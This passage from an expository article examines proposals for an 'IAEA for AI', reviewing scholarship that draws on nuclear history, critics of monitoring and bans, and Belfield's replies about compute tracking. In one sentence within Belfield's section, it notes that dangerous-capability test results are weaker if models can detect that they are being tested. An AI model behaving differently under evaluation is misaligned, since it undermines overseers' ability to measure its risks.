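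Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the wider web for English-language works that combined artificial intelligence with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA", "CERN" and "atoms for peace". After scanning titles, abstracts and introductions, Hatz kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear experience, then found more through their reference lists. Hatz excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no explicit recommendations, or argued only for extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI. That left 43 works, which Hatz sorted by the problem they address:

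- The early development of a transformative technology, especially the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first attempts at international control
- International security and strategy, including deterrence and races between rival powers
- International institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is a frequent model
- Domestic safety regulation, with lessons from bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

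The "nuclear analogy" is therefore much broader than the "IAEA for AI", which falls mostly under the third heading.

Hatz finds that the analogy supplies concepts, warnings and a wider range of policy options. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction to AI as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power could attack a rival's AI infrastructure, and that threat might deter either from trying to dominate the other. Stafford and colleagues combine models of arms races and patent races, and find that spending on safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

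The warnings come from policies that failed or would fail if copied. Ord looks at how Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He concludes that a leading AI developer should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give it more time later. Hatz also counts the criticism of an "IAEA for AI" as a useful warning, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is a lesson too.

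The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy, and a 1946 American report proposed an international body with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. Neither idea succeeded, but because serious people once discussed them, it is easier today to discuss international control of compute without sounding absurd.

Hatz's argument is convincing about scholarship, but the review's selection rules favour authors who studied a nuclear case and drew recommendations from it. Someone who looked at nuclear history, found nothing useful and said so briefly would probably not be among the 43. The review therefore shows that the analogy can be useful, but not how often people who try it find it useful.

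Copying an institution also requires more similarity than borrowing a concept. Altman's remark to the Senate fits Hatz's third use, since he was arguing that a global agency was conceivable. OpenAI's proposal a few days later went further and listed powers for such an agency, so critics had good reason to ask whether those powers would work on AI.

### What a historian of the agency adds

Röhrlich, who wrote a history of the IAEA, corrects both sides of the debate over the analogy. Opponents sometimes argue that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses, while AI has none. Röhrlich replies that most nuclear proliferation crises have been disputes about where that line is. Governments, lawyers and engineers had to work it out, and they still argue about it.

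Another argument is that Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that AI has had no such shock. Röhrlich calls this account too simple. The people who designed nuclear governance were as uncertain about the future of nuclear energy as people are now about the future of AI, and several of them believed that nobody could stop the bomb from spreading.

Nuclear history does not give supporters of an "IAEA for AI" a blueprint. States adopted the instruments they were willing to agree on, not the most foolproof ones. The IAEA's inspection system is therefore what governments would accept at particular times and for particular reasons, and supporters can't assume it is the best anyone could have designed. Governments negotiating over AI may accept more inspection or less.

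### Critics, and the function each one attacks

Many critics of an "IAEA for AI" object to monitoring. Stewart's *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) responds directly to OpenAI. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, Stewart argues that AI is intangible and therefore hard to safeguard the way inspectors safeguard nuclear material. This objection applies to the inspections and audits OpenAI had proposed, but OpenAI had also suggested tracking compute and energy, which are tangible. Stewart's preferred alternative, advisory missions on physical protection, is also part of the IAEA's work.

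Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the London institute Chatham House, that verification like the IAEA's would not work for AI. They write that a nuclear bomb needs special materials that leave measurable traces, whereas AI is mostly software, has many uses and is increasingly open-source.

Afina and Lewis name Altman and Guterres as the people calling for an agency. Their argument has some force against Altman's proposal, although it applies better to finished AI models than to data centres. But it refutes a design that Guterres hadn't proposed. When their article was published in June 2023, he had told reporters only that he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA, without mentioning inspectors. Afina and Lewis also want an international agency, one that would gather evidence like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change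 and might set regularly updated standards and rules like the International Telecommunication Union. Three weeks after their article, Guterres named the climate panel as one of his three models for an agency.

In *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, Kaushik and Korda instead criticize sensational coverage, such as a widely shared story about a military drone turning on its operator in a simulation that never took place. They see comparing AI to nuclear weapons as part of the same problem. Nuclear weapons are a specific technology with no use except destruction, and only states have them, whereas AI includes social media algorithms and medical diagnostics, and private citizens can use it. They distinguish two approaches to nuclear risk, complete elimination and incremental regulation, and warn against simplistic rules that would stifle AI's potential.

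Kaushik and Korda's objection is a good argument against banning AI, but it has little bearing on the IAEA, which promotes nuclear technology. Backovsky and Bryson point out that the agency's work extends to medicine, agriculture and law enforcement, so its subject is more varied than a comparison with bombs implies. The IAEA is an example of incremental regulation under Kaushik and Korda's own distinction. Of the proposals coded earlier, none that names the IAEA includes a ban. The closest is the "Compute Pause Button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues, to which the objection would at least be relevant.

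The question of a ban came up again in October 2026, when Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* quoted the analyst Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy. He thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely because nobody could control the spread of the technology. AI has many users, spreads quickly, and can be built into many other systems, often with both civilian and military uses. He says calls for a comprehensive ban are politically understandable, but verifying one would be practically impossible.

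Kozyulin is probably right about a comprehensive ban, but an agency that monitored only the largest training runs would not need to follow every user, just as nuclear inspectors don't follow everyone who uses electricity. His other point, that states may keep their most advanced work secret, is harder to answer. It applies to any agency with inspectors, including one that only counts chips, because a government can leave a military data centre off its declaration.

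Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that Guterres wanted an equivalent of the IAEA to promote the safe use of AI, while Altman had suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI. The commission is an American body that regulates the operation of nuclear plants, which the IAEA cannot do. Even critics who accept that nuclear institutions offer some lessons therefore have to ask which institution a speaker means.

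Horowitz and Kahn, writing for AI Frontiers, object to the nuclear framework as a whole, arguing that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. This argument works well against proposals that treat an "IAEA for AI" as the answer to AI in general. It is weaker against proposals limited to frontier models, because a general-purpose system does not belong to a single sector, and a hospital regulator cannot check how a developer trained it.

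### Belfield's replies

Belfield identifies three common objections to the IAEA analogy: states don't agree on the risk, AI is intangible software, and the IAEA has failed. Stewart makes a version of the first, arguing that states must agree on what a global threat is, and that it is credible, before they will act together. In 2023 Stewart thought that nobody had established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, and Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence of catastrophic risk.

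Belfield replies that by 2024 the main governments agreed to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, though scientists had not reached a consensus. Belfield also proposes that governments start testing before they agree on how serious the risk is. They would test each new generation of models for specific dangers, such as how much a model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon, and the results would help settle the question. This is a sensible first step because testing doesn't require a treaty. But governments could accept the same results and still disagree about what to do, and the results are less conclusive if models can detect that they are being tested.

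Belfield answers the second objection by arguing that training requires physical resources, even though a trained model may be intangible. If current trends continued, the largest training runs of 2030 would use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 did, tens of millions of advanced chips, and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. The supply chain is also narrow. Belfield counts only one to three companies for many steps in making AI chips, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. An agency could therefore monitor a training run much as the IAEA monitors uranium enrichment. Backovsky and Bryson add that all computing takes space and energy, and that data centres need physical and cyber protection like that of nuclear plants.

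This is a strong reply to Afina and Lewis on training, but it doesn't help once a developer has released a model's weights. Belfield more or less concedes the point about finished models. Kozyulin's worry about uncontrolled spread therefore still applies to models already in circulation.

The third objection comes from Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, who wrote in 2023 that the IAEA model had "already failed". Belfield answers that most assessments find the agency remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting breaches. Afina and Lewis, who oppose the analogy, also call its safeguards record extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. But Belfield's answer is mostly about detection, and the worst disappointments have come after inspectors reported a problem. His answer would not satisfy someone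 who meant that the whole system of inspection and response had failed.

### Objections that apply to every version

One objection applies however a proponent defines the agency. Private companies hold most of the technology, as Durbin told the Senate and many critics have said since. An agency made up of governments would need those companies' cooperation, or laws to compel it, whether it wanted to inspect their models, write standards for them or share them with poorer countries. The IAEA audits private as well as public installations, so the problem isn't insoluble. But governments created the nuclear industry and already controlled much of it when the IAEA opened.

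The other objection comes from Hausenloy and Dennis, whose work Hatz reviewed. They warn that AI develops faster than institutions can respond. This would affect both inspectors using an outdated threshold and training programmes that teach officials about last year's systems.

The table matches the main objections with the functions they affect. The matching is this reference's own.

| Objection | Raised by | Applies to | Leaves standing |
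|---|---|---|---|
| Software leaves no physical trace | Stewart; Afina and Lewis | Inspecting and tracking finished models | Counting chips; standards; sharing access |
| AI has too many users to control its spread | Kozyulin, in Lenta.ru | A general ban; control of models after release | Monitoring of the largest training runs |
| States do not agree on the danger | Stewart | Binding limits, compulsory inspection, penalties | Research, voluntary testing, sharing benefits |
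| AI is not a weapon to eliminate | Kaushik and Korda | Schemes that prohibit development | Nearly every proposal that names the IAEA |
| Private companies hold the technology | Durbin; Stewart | Every version | None, without laws or company cooperation |
| Institutions respond too slowly | Hausenloy and Dennis, in Hatz | Every version | None entirely, though advice is easier to update than a treaty |

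### Is it useful to stay vague?

There is a reasonable case for keeping proposals for an "IAEA for AI" vague, even though being specific is the obvious way to stop critics from attacking designs that nobody proposed. Maas describes how a broad term such as "ethical AI" can help people reach an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which they back a shared programme for different reasons. In the same way, one government might support an "IAEA for AI" because it wants inspectors in a rival's data centres, and another because it wants cheap access to chips. A vague draft might keep both governments on board long enough for the agency to hire staff, begin testing models and learn what is feasible, whereas a detailed one would lose one of them.

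The summit in Barbados in November 2026, where Guterres called for independent oversight of AI, shows what such an agreement can look like. According to Xinhua, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and that participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. These aims conflict only when an overseer asks to examine a system that a country has built on its own terms. The summit's closing document urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, and no participant had much reason to oppose that.

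The IAEA's origins offer some support for vagueness. According to Cosmos, the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly, in 1946, created a commission to recommend how to eliminate atomic weapons while letting all nations benefit from peaceful nuclear energy. The United States then presented the Baruch Plan, under which countries would have surrendered dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, say that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Eisenhower's 1953 offer was much easier to accept, and 81 nations had approved the IAEA's Statute by October 1956, according to RSIS.

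However, the two attempts differed at least as much in their demands as in their clarity. The Baruch Plan asked states to give up a great deal, while Atoms for Peace offered them help. Zaidi and Dafoe, also in Hatz's review, blame the Baruch Plan's failure on Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, and vaguer terms would not have removed any of these obstacles. The Statute was also specific. The text that governments approved almost three years after Eisenhower's speech set out who would vote, when safeguards would apply and what would follow a breach. Governments kept inspection narrow and left its expansion for later, which is a precedent for starting with modest powers rather than undefined ones.

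Backovsky and Bryson think the delay helped the IAEA. It had years to build expertise and legitimacy, so it was ready to take on the NPT's safeguards when the treaty came into force in 1970. They conclude that governments should create an AI agency soon, because it too will need time to mature. But they also say the world cannot wait 12 years for a system of AI control, and the IAEA had nearly 13 years to prepare. Each state can also refuse powers that are added later, and dozens of states with safeguards agreements still have no additional protocol in force.

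Vagueness can also put people off, because opponents can assume the most intrusive version of a proposal that doesn't specify its powers, as several of the critics above did. The wide support of 2023 also weakened once the UN's advisory body asked governments about an actual agency.

A coalition can probably postpone inspection for a while, because negotiators would learn from voluntary tests and chip counts what inspectors could usefully measure. Penalties are harder to postpone. Before anyone has broken the rules, a government does not know whether a penalty will fall on a friend or a rival, so it may accept a general rule. Once the offender is known, its allies have a reason to object, as Russia did over Syria.

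The terms for sharing benefits are the most urgent issue to settle. The IAEA attached conditions to its assistance from the beginning. If an AI agency gave out model weights before its members had agreed on conditions, it could not take the weights back, and it would have less to offer in return for inspection later.
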